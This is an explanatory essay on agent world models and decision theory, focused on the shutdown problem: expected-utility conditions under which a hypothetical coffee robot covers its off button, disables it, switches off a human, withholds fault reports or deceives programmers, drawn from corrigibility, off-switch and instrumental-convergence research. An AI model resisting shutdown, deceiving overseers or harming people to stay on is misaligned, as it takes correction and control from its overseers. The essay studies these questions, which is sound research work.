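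A person also played inside Dreamer 4's world model to test it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, against 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model tested. After the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, large structures that nobody had built soon appeared. Dreamer 4's model takes in only the last 9.6 seconds, so it can't reliably keep track of anything that has been out of view for longer.

Most of the training video didn't need a record of which keys the player pressed. With these records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model gained 85 per cent of the benefit of full records on one measure of image accuracy, and 100 per cent on another. Researchers are also building world models for software. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?*, a 2026 survey, cites WebWorld, a large world model for training agents that use the web.

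### Does a capable agent need a model at all?

Developers can also train a policy directly by reward, without building a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent must still have learned a model if it can reach a wide enough range of goals.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose the coffee robot is told to either press a green button and then make 100 trips down the corridor with at most k spills, or press a blue button and then make 100 trips with more than k spills. Spills are a matter of luck, so the robot's best strategy is to press the button for the likelier result. If the chance of a spill on each trip is 0.1, a perfect agent presses blue for every k up to 9 and green from 10 upwards. Someone who tries every k will see the robot switch to green at 10, and can infer that the chance of a spill is about 10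 in 100.

The general result concerns composite goals, which are sequences of sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The 100-trip goal has depth 201, with one sub-goal for the button and two for each trip. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, and

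$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a spill chance of 0.1, a depth of 201 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.03. The bound shrinks as n grows, so even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the error can be more than three times that chance, so a very capable agent may still be badly wrong about rare events.

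Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that pursue only goals about the next step. Such an agent can be optimal even though we can't infer useful bounds on any transition probability from its policy.

In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition probabilities from trained agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the same rate as the theorem's error bound.

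The theorem requires a finite world whose transition probabilities never change, and an agent that sees the full state and never randomizes. Every state must also be reachable from every other. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a world where shutdown is permanent, because no action leads out of the shutdown state.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize and to worlds they can only partly observe. For randomizing agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing.

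The theorem shows that an outsider could compute a model of the world from the agent's choices. It doesn't show that the agent uses one to plan, as Richens and colleagues point out, so the word "contain" in the paper's title is easy to over-read. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. Savage's theorem recovers the probabilities an agent acts on, even if they are badly wrong. Richens and colleagues can instead recover the world's actual probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds in that world.

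### What an action causes and what it is evidence for

A model can predict perfectly what usually accompanies an action and still be wrong about what the action would cause. Suppose the coffee robot can send its supervisors a fault report at the start of each run. The robot is faulty in a fifth of runs. When it is faulty, it always sends a report, and the supervisors stop it with probability 0.9. When it is healthy, it never sends one, and they stop it with probability 0.1. The supervisors decide by inspecting the robot and don't read the reports.

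Suppose a robot doesn't know whether it is faulty and is deciding whether to report. In past runs, supervisors stopped 90 per cent of the robots that reported and 10 per cent of those that didn't. The robot is faulty with probability 0.2, and its risk of being stopped is 0.9 if it is faulty and 0.1 if it isn't. Withholding the report doesn't repair a fault, so its overall risk is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 whether it reports or not. A robot that took the past rates as the effect of reporting would wrongly conclude that withholding the report cuts its risk from 0.9 to 0.1.

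Evidential decision theory uses the first pair of numbers, and causal decision theory uses the second. If s stands for facts that the action can't affect, such as whether the robot is faulty, the two theories calculate

$$EU_{\text{evidential}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_o P(o \mid s,a)\,U(o)$$

$$EU_{\text{causal}}(a) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_o P(o \mid s,a)\,U(o)$$

The only difference is that the evidential agent revises its probability for s based on its own action. If it preferred to keep running, it would give up some utility to withhold the report and gain nothing by doing so. If it could run a self-test, the disagreement would disappear, because once it knew that it was faulty, it would learn nothing more about its condition from its decision about the report.

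The example makes evidential decision theory look bad, but causal decision theory looks worse in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a clear box that holds 1,000 dollars. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put a million dollars in the opaque box if they expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An evidential agent expects 990,000 dollars from taking one box and 11,000 from taking both, so it takes one. A causal agent reasons that the contents are already fixed, so taking both always adds 1,000 dollars. It takes both, and usually leaves with 1,000 dollars. Philosophers still disagree about which agent is right.

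Past records alone can't supply the causal probabilities in the report example. No faulty robot ever withheld its report, so the records don't show what would happen if one did. The agent has to know how the supervisors decide, or somebody has to experiment. If robots sometimes decided at random whether to report, supervisors would stop 26 per cent of those that did and 26 per cent of those that didn't. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this remedy in *Embedded Agency* (2019) and note that it can fail when others can predict the agent. For example, an employer may overlook a single random theft, but that wouldn't show how the employer would treat an agent that steals as a matter of policy.

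World models learned from recordings can make the same mistake. Suppose a Minecraft player turns left because she remembers a cave there. A model whose 9.6-second context no longer includes the cave could learn that turning left makes caves appear.

Hafner and colleagues took precautions against related errors in Dreamer 4. The outputs that depend on the current task can read from the world model, but the world model receives no information about the task. Otherwise it might predict wood whenever the task was to collect wood. They also trained the model's predictions on ordinary stretches of play, because using stretches chosen for the player's success would have made the predictions too optimistic.

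### Choosing the most overestimated action

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value will, on average, overestimate that action's value, even if its model's errors average out to zero. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the agent estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, but the agent will get 0 from the action it chooses. With 100 actions the highest estimate averages about 2.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

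In *The optimizer's curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler named the effect and showed that anyone who takes such estimates at face value will be disappointed on average. The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Smith and Winkler corrected their simulated figures in 2007, and the pattern still held.

When ten actions are equally good, the agent overestimates the one it chooses but loses no actual utility by choosing it. The optimizer's curse lowers the agent's actual utility when it knows the value of some options better than others. If an eleventh action is worth exactly 1 and the agent knows this, that action is the best available, but at least one of the ten worthless actions will look better about 82 per cent of the time. The agent is biased towards the actions it understands least, and the bias gets worse as it considers more options.

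The standard remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If true values vary around 0 with standard deviation 1, and errors have the same spread, the agent should halve each uncertain estimate. The known action keeps its value of 1, so an uncertain action needs a raw estimate above 2 to beat it.

Demski and Garrabrant give an example where the correction helps much more. The true values are normally distributed with variance 1, and each measurement is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A measurement of 9.3 almost certainly means a true value of −0.7, since the only alternative is 19.3. A Bayesian agent can therefore remove nearly all the noise, while a naive one mostly picks options whose measurements were 10 too high.

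Correcting the agent's estimates with a Bayesian prior doesn't fully solve the problem. The correction often requires too much computation, and the corrected estimates are only as good as the prior. An agent that searches hard for a plan with a high corrected estimate may find one whose estimate is high only because the prior is wrong.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous utilities

Suppose the coffee robot's utility is 10 for every hot cup, without limit. It is carrying a lukewarm cup, which has utility 8, when a stranger promises it 10¹⁵ hot cups tomorrow in exchange for that one. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promised coffee has utility 10¹⁶. The robot will therefore hand over the cup unless it puts the chance that he is honest below 8 in 10¹⁶, in which case he can promise more.

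The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager, although the mugger doesn't need to promise anything infinite. The problem is partly about utilities, since a robot with these utilities and correct probabilities would be right, by its own standards, to hand over the cup. But its probabilities are very unlikely to be correct. The robot couldn't learn from any record of past strangers whether the chance is 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁷, and it would hand over the cup at 10⁻¹⁵ but keep it at 10⁻¹⁷.

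Weighting hypotheses by simplicity, as AIXI does, doesn't help much. Changing 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ in a program adds one character, which might divide the program's weight by a few hundred, but it multiplies the promised reward by 10⁹⁰. If rewards have no upper limit, the expected utility of every action can be infinite or undefined, in which case the agent can't rank its actions.

Capping the utility function prevents this. With a cap of 1,000, for example, the robot could refuse any stranger it considered less than 0.8 per cent likely to be honest. But an agent near its cap has almost no reason to prefer a much better outcome to a slightly better one.

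Another proposal, which goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. But small risks add up over many trips. If the robot ignored any chance below one in 1,000, it would ignore a one-in-2,000 chance of wrecking its motor on each trip, and over 1,000 trips it would have about a 39 per cent chance of wrecking it.

### A model that leaves out the agent

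The models so far have treated the agent's action as an input from outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but is not part of the game. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, and they call such an agent embedded.

AIXI is an agent of the video-game kind. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes it as assuming that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. A coffee robot built this way could learn that a broken motor doesn't respond to its commands, because the motor is part of the environment. But it would have no hypothesis in which spilled coffee reaches its processor and changes how it chooses, and its model might not include the possibility of being switched off either.

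An agent that is part of the world it models is too small to hold a complete model of that world, because the model would have to describe the whole agent, including the model itself. The true world is therefore not among the agent's hypotheses.

Bayesian updating still offers some protection. If an agent starts with ten equally weighted hypotheses, its total prediction loss will never exceed the best hypothesis's loss by more than about 3.3 bits. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that this guarantee covers only prediction. The agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, or it may get the causal structure wrong, and then it may choose badly even though it predicts well.

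An agent that can reason about its own program faces a stranger difficulty, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with the five-and-ten problem. The agent may take either 5 dollars or 10, and knows both its own code and the world's. It searches for a proof of what it would get in each case. If it finds a proof that taking the 5 is better, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

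1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will find the proof, given enough time, and take the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's own logic can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any statement for which this can be shown is itself provable. So P is provable, and the agent takes the 5.

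The agent passes up the better option because it wrongly predicts what would happen if it took it, and its choice keeps that prediction from being tested. Probabilities don't obviously fix this. An agent that is certain it won't take the 10 gives that action probability zero, so the expected utility conditional on taking it is zero divided by zero. A little uncertainty gives the expected utility a value, but not necessarily a sensible one. For example, the agent might think it would take the 10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect disaster to follow.

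Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to get stuck in this way, but they argue that nobody has a satisfactory account of what "if I took the other action" means for an agent that is part of its own model. That seems fair, although it gives little indication of how often the gap would matter in practice.

Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and observations together, as one sequence. Its actions then change how much weight it gives each hypothesis about the world, so it reasons evidentially. They proved that if an adversary picks the actions, the agent can fail to learn even a world in which each observation repeats the last action. Whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself is an open question. With a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities sum to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable world.

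They are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, a version that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built with an oracle that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The oracle randomizes where a definite answer would be contradictory. This lets the agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain agents like itself. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the problem of fitting a good model inside a small agent.

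## What does the agent do when it can predict its own shutdown?

Suppose the coffee robot has a shutdown button on its back that cuts its power, and the robot's world model includes the people who might press it. A press, like a spill, is then an event that could follow the robot's actions. The robot can estimate how likely a press is, predict how it would affect the coffee, and check whether any available action would make a press more or less likely.

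For this it needs two values. V_on is the expected utility the robot predicts if nobody presses the button, and V_off is the expected utility it predicts if somebody does. Both cover everything that happens afterwards, so V_off includes whatever happens to the coffee once the robot has stopped. If an action leads to a press with probability p and costs c in utility, its expected utility is

$$EU = (1-p)\,V_{\text{on}} + p\,V_{\text{off}} - c$$

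Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives such an agent three options: leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. He calls an agent shutdown-averse if it would reliably choose to prevent a press, and shutdown-seeking if it would reliably choose to cause one. Let p_leave, p_prevent and p_cause be the robot's probabilities of a press after each choice. Leaving the button alone costs nothing, and interfering in either direction costs c. Subtracting the expected utility of leaving the button alone from that of preventing a press gives (p_leave − p_prevent)(V_on − V_off) − c. The robot therefore pays to prevent a press when

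$$(p_{\text{leave}} - p_{\text{prevent}})(V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}) > c$$

and, by the same subtraction, pays to cause one when

$$(p_{\text{cause}} - p_{\text{leave}})(V_{\text{off}} - V_{\text{on}}) > c$$

Each left-hand side is the change in the probability of a press multiplied by how much a press matters. The two conditions can't both hold, because V_on can't be both higher and lower than V_off. If neither holds, the robot leaves the button alone.

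On a day when the corridor is certainly dry, the robot will deliver hot coffee unless someone stops it, so V_on is 10. It thinks there is a 0.2 chance that someone will press the button on the way (p_leave = 0.2). It could wedge a tray over the button, which would make a press impossible (p_prevent = 0), or back into a wall and press the button itself (p_cause = 1). Either action would scratch the paintwork, which lowers the robot's utility by 1 whether or not a press follows (c = 1).

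The robot prevents the press if 0.2 × (10 − V_off) is more than 1, so if V_off is below 5. It causes the press if 0.8 × (V_off − 10) is more than 1, so if V_off is above 11.25. If V_off is between 5 and 11.25, it leaves the button alone.

| V_off | EU(leave) | EU(prevent) | EU(cause) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | −1 | Prevent |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 | Tie between leave and prevent |
| 8 | 9.6 | 9 | 7 | Leave |
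| 11.25 | 10.25 | 9 | 10.25 | Tie between leave and cause |
| 15 | 11 | 9 | 14 | Cause |

If no coffee arrives after a shutdown, and that outcome has utility 0, the robot covers its button.

For any cost c of interfering, the robot leaves the button alone when V_off is between 10 − 5c and 10 + 1.25c. When c is 0.1, this range runs from 9.5 to 10.125, and it shrinks to the single value 10 as c falls to zero. Unless V_off is exactly 10, the robot leaves the button alone only because c is too high. A more capable robot that finds ways to interfere with a lower c will leave the button alone in fewer cases, even though its goal hasn't changed.

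*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a case where a robot can avoid being switched off without losing any utility. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for a person who may switch it off. Suppose the person allows the plan with probability 0.8 whatever its merits, and shutdown has utility 0. If the plan has utility 10, waiting has an expected utility of 8, so the robot acts at once. If the plan has utility −20, waiting has an expected utility of −16, so the robot switches itself off. The expected utility of waiting is a weighted average of the utilities of the other two options, so it can never exceed the higher of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the person's decision as evidence about the plan's merits, which changes the calculation.

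### The same goal with different predictions

Suppose V_off is 0, but the tray keeps slipping, so covering the button only cuts the risk of a press from 0.2 to 0.15. The robot would then gain 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 by covering the button, which is less than the 1 it gives up to do so, and it leaves the button uncovered. It does the same if the tray works perfectly but the initial risk is only 0.05. If the initial risk were 0.5, a working tray would gain the robot 5, and it would cover the button. The robot therefore has more reason to interfere when it thinks people are more likely to shut it down.

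V_off is also higher when the goal might be achieved without the robot. If the robot assigns probability 0.7 to a colleague bringing hot coffee after a shutdown, V_off rises from 0 to 7. Preventing the press would then gain only 0.6, so the robot leaves the button alone.

Similarly, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro writes in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that losing one copy of a system is less catastrophic when many are running. He thinks each copy still has a reason to protect itself, because it will be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. The coffee robot could reason the same way about its colleague. If it put the chance of the colleague remembering the coffee at 0.4, V_off would be 4 and it would cover the button.

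The robot also gains more from disabling the button the longer it expects to work. Suppose it is due to deliver 100 cups, one a day, each worth 10 in utility, and every morning there is a 1 per cent chance that someone shuts it down for good before the delivery. It can expect to deliver about 63 cups. Permanently disabling the button on the first morning would raise that to 100, a gain of about 372 in utility. A robot with the same daily risk but only one cup to deliver would gain 0.1.

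None of this applies if the agent's model doesn't include shutdown. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, which uses a learned model to plan its moves in Go and Atari games. He is fairly confident that this model doesn't include the possibility of people shutting MuZero down, and that MuZero couldn't stop them even if the model included it. So, roughly speaking, whether MuZero shuts down depends only on what people want, not on its goal.

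Either of MuZero's limitations would be enough to remove an agent's reason to prevent shutdown. If an agent can't affect the chance of a press, p_prevent and p_leave are equal and it gains nothing by trying. If its model leaves out shutdown, it calculates as though p were 0 for every action, and V_off drops out of the formula. A coffee robot with no button in its model would calculate an expected utility of 10 for leaving its back uncovered and 9 for covering it, even if the true chance of a press were 0.2.

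This safety is fragile. A robot that learns what the button does may start to cover it, even if its utilities stay the same, and developers have good reasons to want agents with better models of the world. An agent can also obstruct a shutdown it hasn't predicted. For instance, the coffee robot might close a door behind it to keep the corridor dry, locking out the only person near enough to press the button.

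### No survival instinct is needed

The calculation contains no term for staying alive. The robot would give up just as much utility to avoid a flat battery or a locked door that was equally likely and had the same effect on the coffee. If it could hand the cup to someone reliable before someone pressed the button, V_off would be 10 and it would have no reason to cover the button, whereas a robot that valued its own survival would still have a reason to. For the coffee robot, staying on is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because it helps achieve something else it values.

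In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) says of a chess robot, "If it is turned off or destroyed, it plays no more games of chess". Actions that allow this therefore have very low utility for the robot. His later essay derives the same conclusion from expected utility. A robot that expects to win 1,000 more games would give up as many as 200 of them to remove a 0.2 chance of someone unplugging it. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it also has a reason to stop him permanently, and its utility function gives no weight to his life. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", by which he means that they follow from the agent's goal without anyone building them in, unless something in the agent explicitly counteracts them.

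In an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell describes a small Markov decision process in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some probability of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Under the best policy, the agent presses that button, however small its chance of being switched off. Russell stresses that the agent has "no built-in survival instinct, nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

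His "however small" holds only if the agent loses nothing by pressing the button. Suppose instead that pressing it delays the coffee by one step and the discount factor is 0.99. The delay lowers the value of the coffee from 10 to 9.9, so the agent presses the button only if it would otherwise have more than a 1 per cent chance of being off before it delivers, which is still a disturbingly low threshold for switching off a person.

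Two other participants in the debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, thought the example had little bearing on real machines. LeCun replied that the robot's reason for self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He is right about a robot whose utility depends only on that one cup, because V_on and V_off are both 10 after the delivery. The robot with 100 cups to deliver still has a reason to protect itself after each of the first 99.

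LeCun also argued that nobody competent would leave safeguards out of the objective. In the formula, such a safeguard is a penalty that raises c. With V_off at 0 and a 0.2 risk of a press, any c above 2 stops the one-cup robot from interfering, but stopping the 100-cup robot would require a c above 372. The penalty also has to apply to every way of preventing a press, including ones the designers didn't think of.

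Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. That risk belongs in p_prevent, so it restrains an agent only while the agent thinks retaliation is likely enough to outweigh the benefit of interfering. Suppose people would certainly shut down the coffee robot if they caught it covering its button. With V_off at 0, the robot would interfere only if it put the chance of getting caught below 0.1. Above 0.2, interfering would make a shutdown more likely, so the robot would leave the button alone even if covering it had no other drawback.

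Zador added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to attack anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. He also pointed out, correctly, that switching off the human is the best policy in the decision process he defined. LeCun and Zador's better arguments are about the penalties, the probabilities and what designers would do, all of which Russell fixed in advance in his example.

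### A model with a separate reward for shutting down

So far, pressing the button has cut the robot's power whatever the robot would choose. Many machines instead receive a signal and have to act on it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that if an agent can choose at any step whether to switch off, and continuing has a strictly higher expected value, its best policy is not to switch off. Such an agent would ignore a press unless the press changed what it valued or expected.

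Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to fix this by giving the agent a separate utility for shutting down after a press. Their model has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a.
2. The programmers press the button or don't, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a final action, which may be to shut itself down.

Unless somebody presses the button, the agent's utility comes from the programmers' first, possibly flawed, attempt to write down their goals. After a press, the agent gets a fixed utility V_off for shutting down and less for doing anything else, so it always shuts down. The remaining question is whether its first action interferes with the button.

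Let V_on(a) be the agent's utility if it takes action a first, nobody presses the button, and it then takes the best final action. Let a\* be the default action. Suppose another action, a⁻, has a lower V_on than a\* but makes a button press less likely. For example, a⁻ might involve deceiving the programmers, which takes time away from the agent's task. By Theorem 1, there is a threshold ζ such that the agent prefers a⁻ to a\* whenever V_off is below ζ.

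For the proof, let q be the probability that nobody presses the button after a\*, and let q + δ be that probability after a⁻. Let χ be the cost of interfering, V_on(a\*) − V_on(a⁻). Both δ and χ are positive. The agent always gets V_off if there is a press, so

$$EU(a^*) = q\,[V_{\text{on}}(a^-) + \chi] + (1-q)\,V_{\text{off}}$$

$$EU(a^-) = (q+\delta)\,V_{\text{on}}(a^-) + (1-q-\delta)\,V_{\text{off}}$$

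Subtracting the first line from the second gives

$$EU(a^-) - EU(a^*) = \delta\,[V_{\text{on}}(a^-) - V_{\text{off}}] - q\,\chi$$

This is positive whenever

$$V_{\text{off}} < \zeta = V_{\text{on}}(a^-) - \frac{q\,\chi}{\delta}$$

which proves the theorem. With the coffee robot's numbers, V_on(a\*) is 10, V_on(a⁻) is 9, q is 0.8, and δ is 0.2. The threshold is 9 − 0.8/0.2 = 5, the same as before.

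The two calculations agree only because the tray makes a press impossible. In the model of Soares and colleagues, interfering lowers utility only if nobody presses the button. A delay that cools the coffee fits this model, since the coffee's temperature doesn't matter if the robot never delivers it. Scratched paintwork lowers utility whether or not someone presses the button. If the tray only cut the risk of a press to 0.15, a robot that scratched the paintwork would interfere when V_off was below −10, and a robot that let the coffee cool would interfere when it was below −7.

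Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which an action a⁺ has a lower V_on than a\* but makes a press more likely. The agent prefers a⁺ whenever V_off is above some threshold. If a⁺ makes a press certain, its lower V_on doesn't matter, and the threshold for the coffee robot is 10 instead of 11.25. The robot would then leave the button alone only when V_off was between 5 and 10.

The theorems don't depend on any special facts about shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with casino gambles. An even chance of 100 dollars or 10 dollars is worth 55 dollars on average. A three-in-four chance of 90 dollars, and otherwise 10, is worth 70. A gambler who maximizes expected winnings will therefore accept a smaller top prize for better odds of winning it. If both results of a coin toss pay 100 dollars, the gambler has no reason to give up anything to bias the coin. Likewise,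 if V_off equals V_on, the agent has no reason to give up anything to influence the button. Proposals to equalize the two values are based on this idea.

Each way of preventing a press has its own threshold, and the agent interferes if V_off is below the highest one. Adding options can therefore only make interference more likely. But if a method requires the agent to give up a lot of utility or is unlikely to work, its threshold may be far below any V_off that a designer would choose, so Theorem 1 doesn't establish that every agent with a button will interfere with it. Thornley has since proved more general theorems that cover some agents that don't maximize expected utility.

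Some actions that fit the theorem's description are benign. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that takes extra trouble to make sure a new subagent will accept shutdown. The agent gives something up to do this, but the effort reassures the programmers and makes them less likely to press the button.

Under some conditions, an agent that seeks shutdown could be safer than one that resists it. The coffee robot would seek shutdown if its brakes failed on a wet floor, because it would expect a spill (utility −20) if it kept rolling and no coffee (utility 0) if somebody stopped it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because causing it may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI agents, reports a proposal by the computer scientist Vincent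 Conitzer to build agents whose primary goal is their own shutdown.

Soares and colleagues point out that a shutdown-seeking agent that can't reach its own button may deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it. Suppose V_off is 100, V_on is 10, and people always stop a robot that throws coffee at them. Even if throwing coffee lowers the robot's utility by 30, the expected utility of throwing it is 70, compared with 28 for behaving well. Shutdown-seeking is much safer if the agent has an easy and harmless way to stop itself.

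### Death in AIXI

The definition of AIXI, the ideal agent that plans for every computable environment at once, doesn't mention shutdown, but its probabilities can still include a possibility of death. Some of the programs it considers produce a few observations and then nothing more, and because of the halting problem, no general method can exclude them. The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can therefore sum to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure.

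Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step. By death they mean that the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. If h is the history so far, a is the agent's action, and e is a possible next observation and reward, the chance of death is

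$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_e P(e \mid h, a)$$

They proved that an agent maximizing expected reward treats this missing probability exactly like a chance of entering a permanent state where every reward is 0. The agent multiplies each possible future reward by its probability and adds up the results, so the missing probability adds nothing. If AIXI expects a total reward of 10 with probability 0.8 and the other 0.2 is missing, its expected reward is 8. The coffee robot got the same result with V_off = 0, but only because somebody decided that no coffee had utility 0, whereas AIXI's zero follows from the mathematics.

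AIXI then avoids or seeks death depending on whether its other rewards are above or below zero. Martin and colleagues proved this for AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows its environment's true probabilities from the start. If all rewards are zero or more, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. The theorems don't cover a mixture of positive and negative rewards, but by the same comparison, death is preferable when the expected total of the remaining rewards is below zero.

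Suppose an agent has ten steps left and expects a reward of 0.8 at each. The value of staying on, V_on, is 8 and the value of being shut down, V_off, is 0, so the agent avoids shutdown. If we subtract 1 from every reward it can receive while on, V_on falls to −2 while V_off stays at 0, so the agent seeks shutdown.

Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the utility of a full run by 10 but doesn't change the utility of a run that ends at once. The result is therefore consistent with the rule that adding the same number to every utility doesn't affect the agent's choices. If the agent also counted shutdown as ten steps with a reward of −1 each, V_off would be −10, and the agent would prefer to stay on by the same margin of 8 as before.

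This can also happen with agents less strange than AIXI. Any agent that adds up rewards until its run ends, and counts nothing afterwards, has a V_off of 0 from that point on. Suppose a designer gives the coffee robot a reward of 3 for a delivery and, to make it hurry, a penalty of 1 for every minute it takes. If the trip takes five minutes, V_on is −2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off before it starts.

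Martin and colleagues suggest making an agent's rewards negative as a safety measure. Such an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, and might therefore never improve itself enough to threaten people. The designers wouldn't have to define a forbidden action and then stop a clever agent from getting round the definition. Martin and colleagues call the idea tentative and admit that a suicidal agent is itself a risk. The proposal has the same weakness as other shutdown-seeking designs, since the agent might find a harmful way to end its run before a harmless one.

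Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since argued, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that interpreting the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural as interpreting it as death. A program that stops producing output may be making no prediction beyond that point, rather than predicting the agent's death. They therefore use the theory of imprecise probability to study other ways to calculate expected utility, and recover the standard value as a special case. If Wyeth and Hutter are right, the theorems about AIμ still describe what it does, but they are weaker evidence about how an agent would respond to a shutdown it actually predicts.

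On the death interpretation, the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it also becomes that it will keep surviving. Suppose the coffee robot starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, which differ only in whether the chance of a permanent shutdown on each trip is 0.2 or zero. Every trip it completes multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.8. After ten trips, the robot gives that hypothesis a probability of about 0.1 and puts the risk on its next trip at about 0.02, even if the true risk is still 0.2. Only a shutdown would be evidence for the dangerous hypothesis, and the robot can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero in the same way, whatever the true risk.

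This holds only for the actions that AIXI takes. In an example from Martin and colleagues, the agent can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never finds evidence that jumping is safe, and it keeps believing that a jump might kill it.

Two coffee robots could differ in the same way over whether to cover a button. Suppose they consider the same two hypotheses and plan one trip at a time, with V_on at 10 and V_off at 0, and covering the button lowers utility by 1. Covering it is worthwhile if the estimated risk is above 0.1. A robot that gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 0.4 estimates the risk at 0.08 and leaves the button alone. After ten trips without a press, its estimate falls to about 0.013. A robot that starts at 0.75 estimates the risk at 0.15 and covers the button. Both hypotheses then predict an uninterrupted trip, so the robot learns nothing about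 the risk and keeps covering the button on every trip, even if nobody in the office ever meant to press it.

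## For how many goals is it better to keep running?

An agent that foresees its shutdown button being pressed compares V_on with V_off, and its goal determines which is higher. A robot that has to fetch coffee does better switched on, while one whose only goal is a silent office might do better switched off. Many writers on AI safety think V_on is higher for nearly every goal. If they are right, people can expect a capable agent to resist shutdown even when they don't know its goal.

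The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its best-known form in 2012, as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that attaining several "instrumental values" would make an agent more likely to realize its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and that these values are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His list includes self-preservation, which covers staying switched on, as well as keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

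Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal. If that is right, we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence, so any prediction has to hold across many goals.

### From useful to likely

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's sentence joins a claim about what would help an agent to a claim about what agents will do. His other paper on the subject, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument for shutdown in three steps:

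1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
2. So agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. So they are likely to avoid shutdown.

The first step is roughly that V_on is higher than V_off. The second step requires more, because the agent interferes only if it gains more from lowering the chance of a press than the cost c. Gallow gives an example in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to gather resources.

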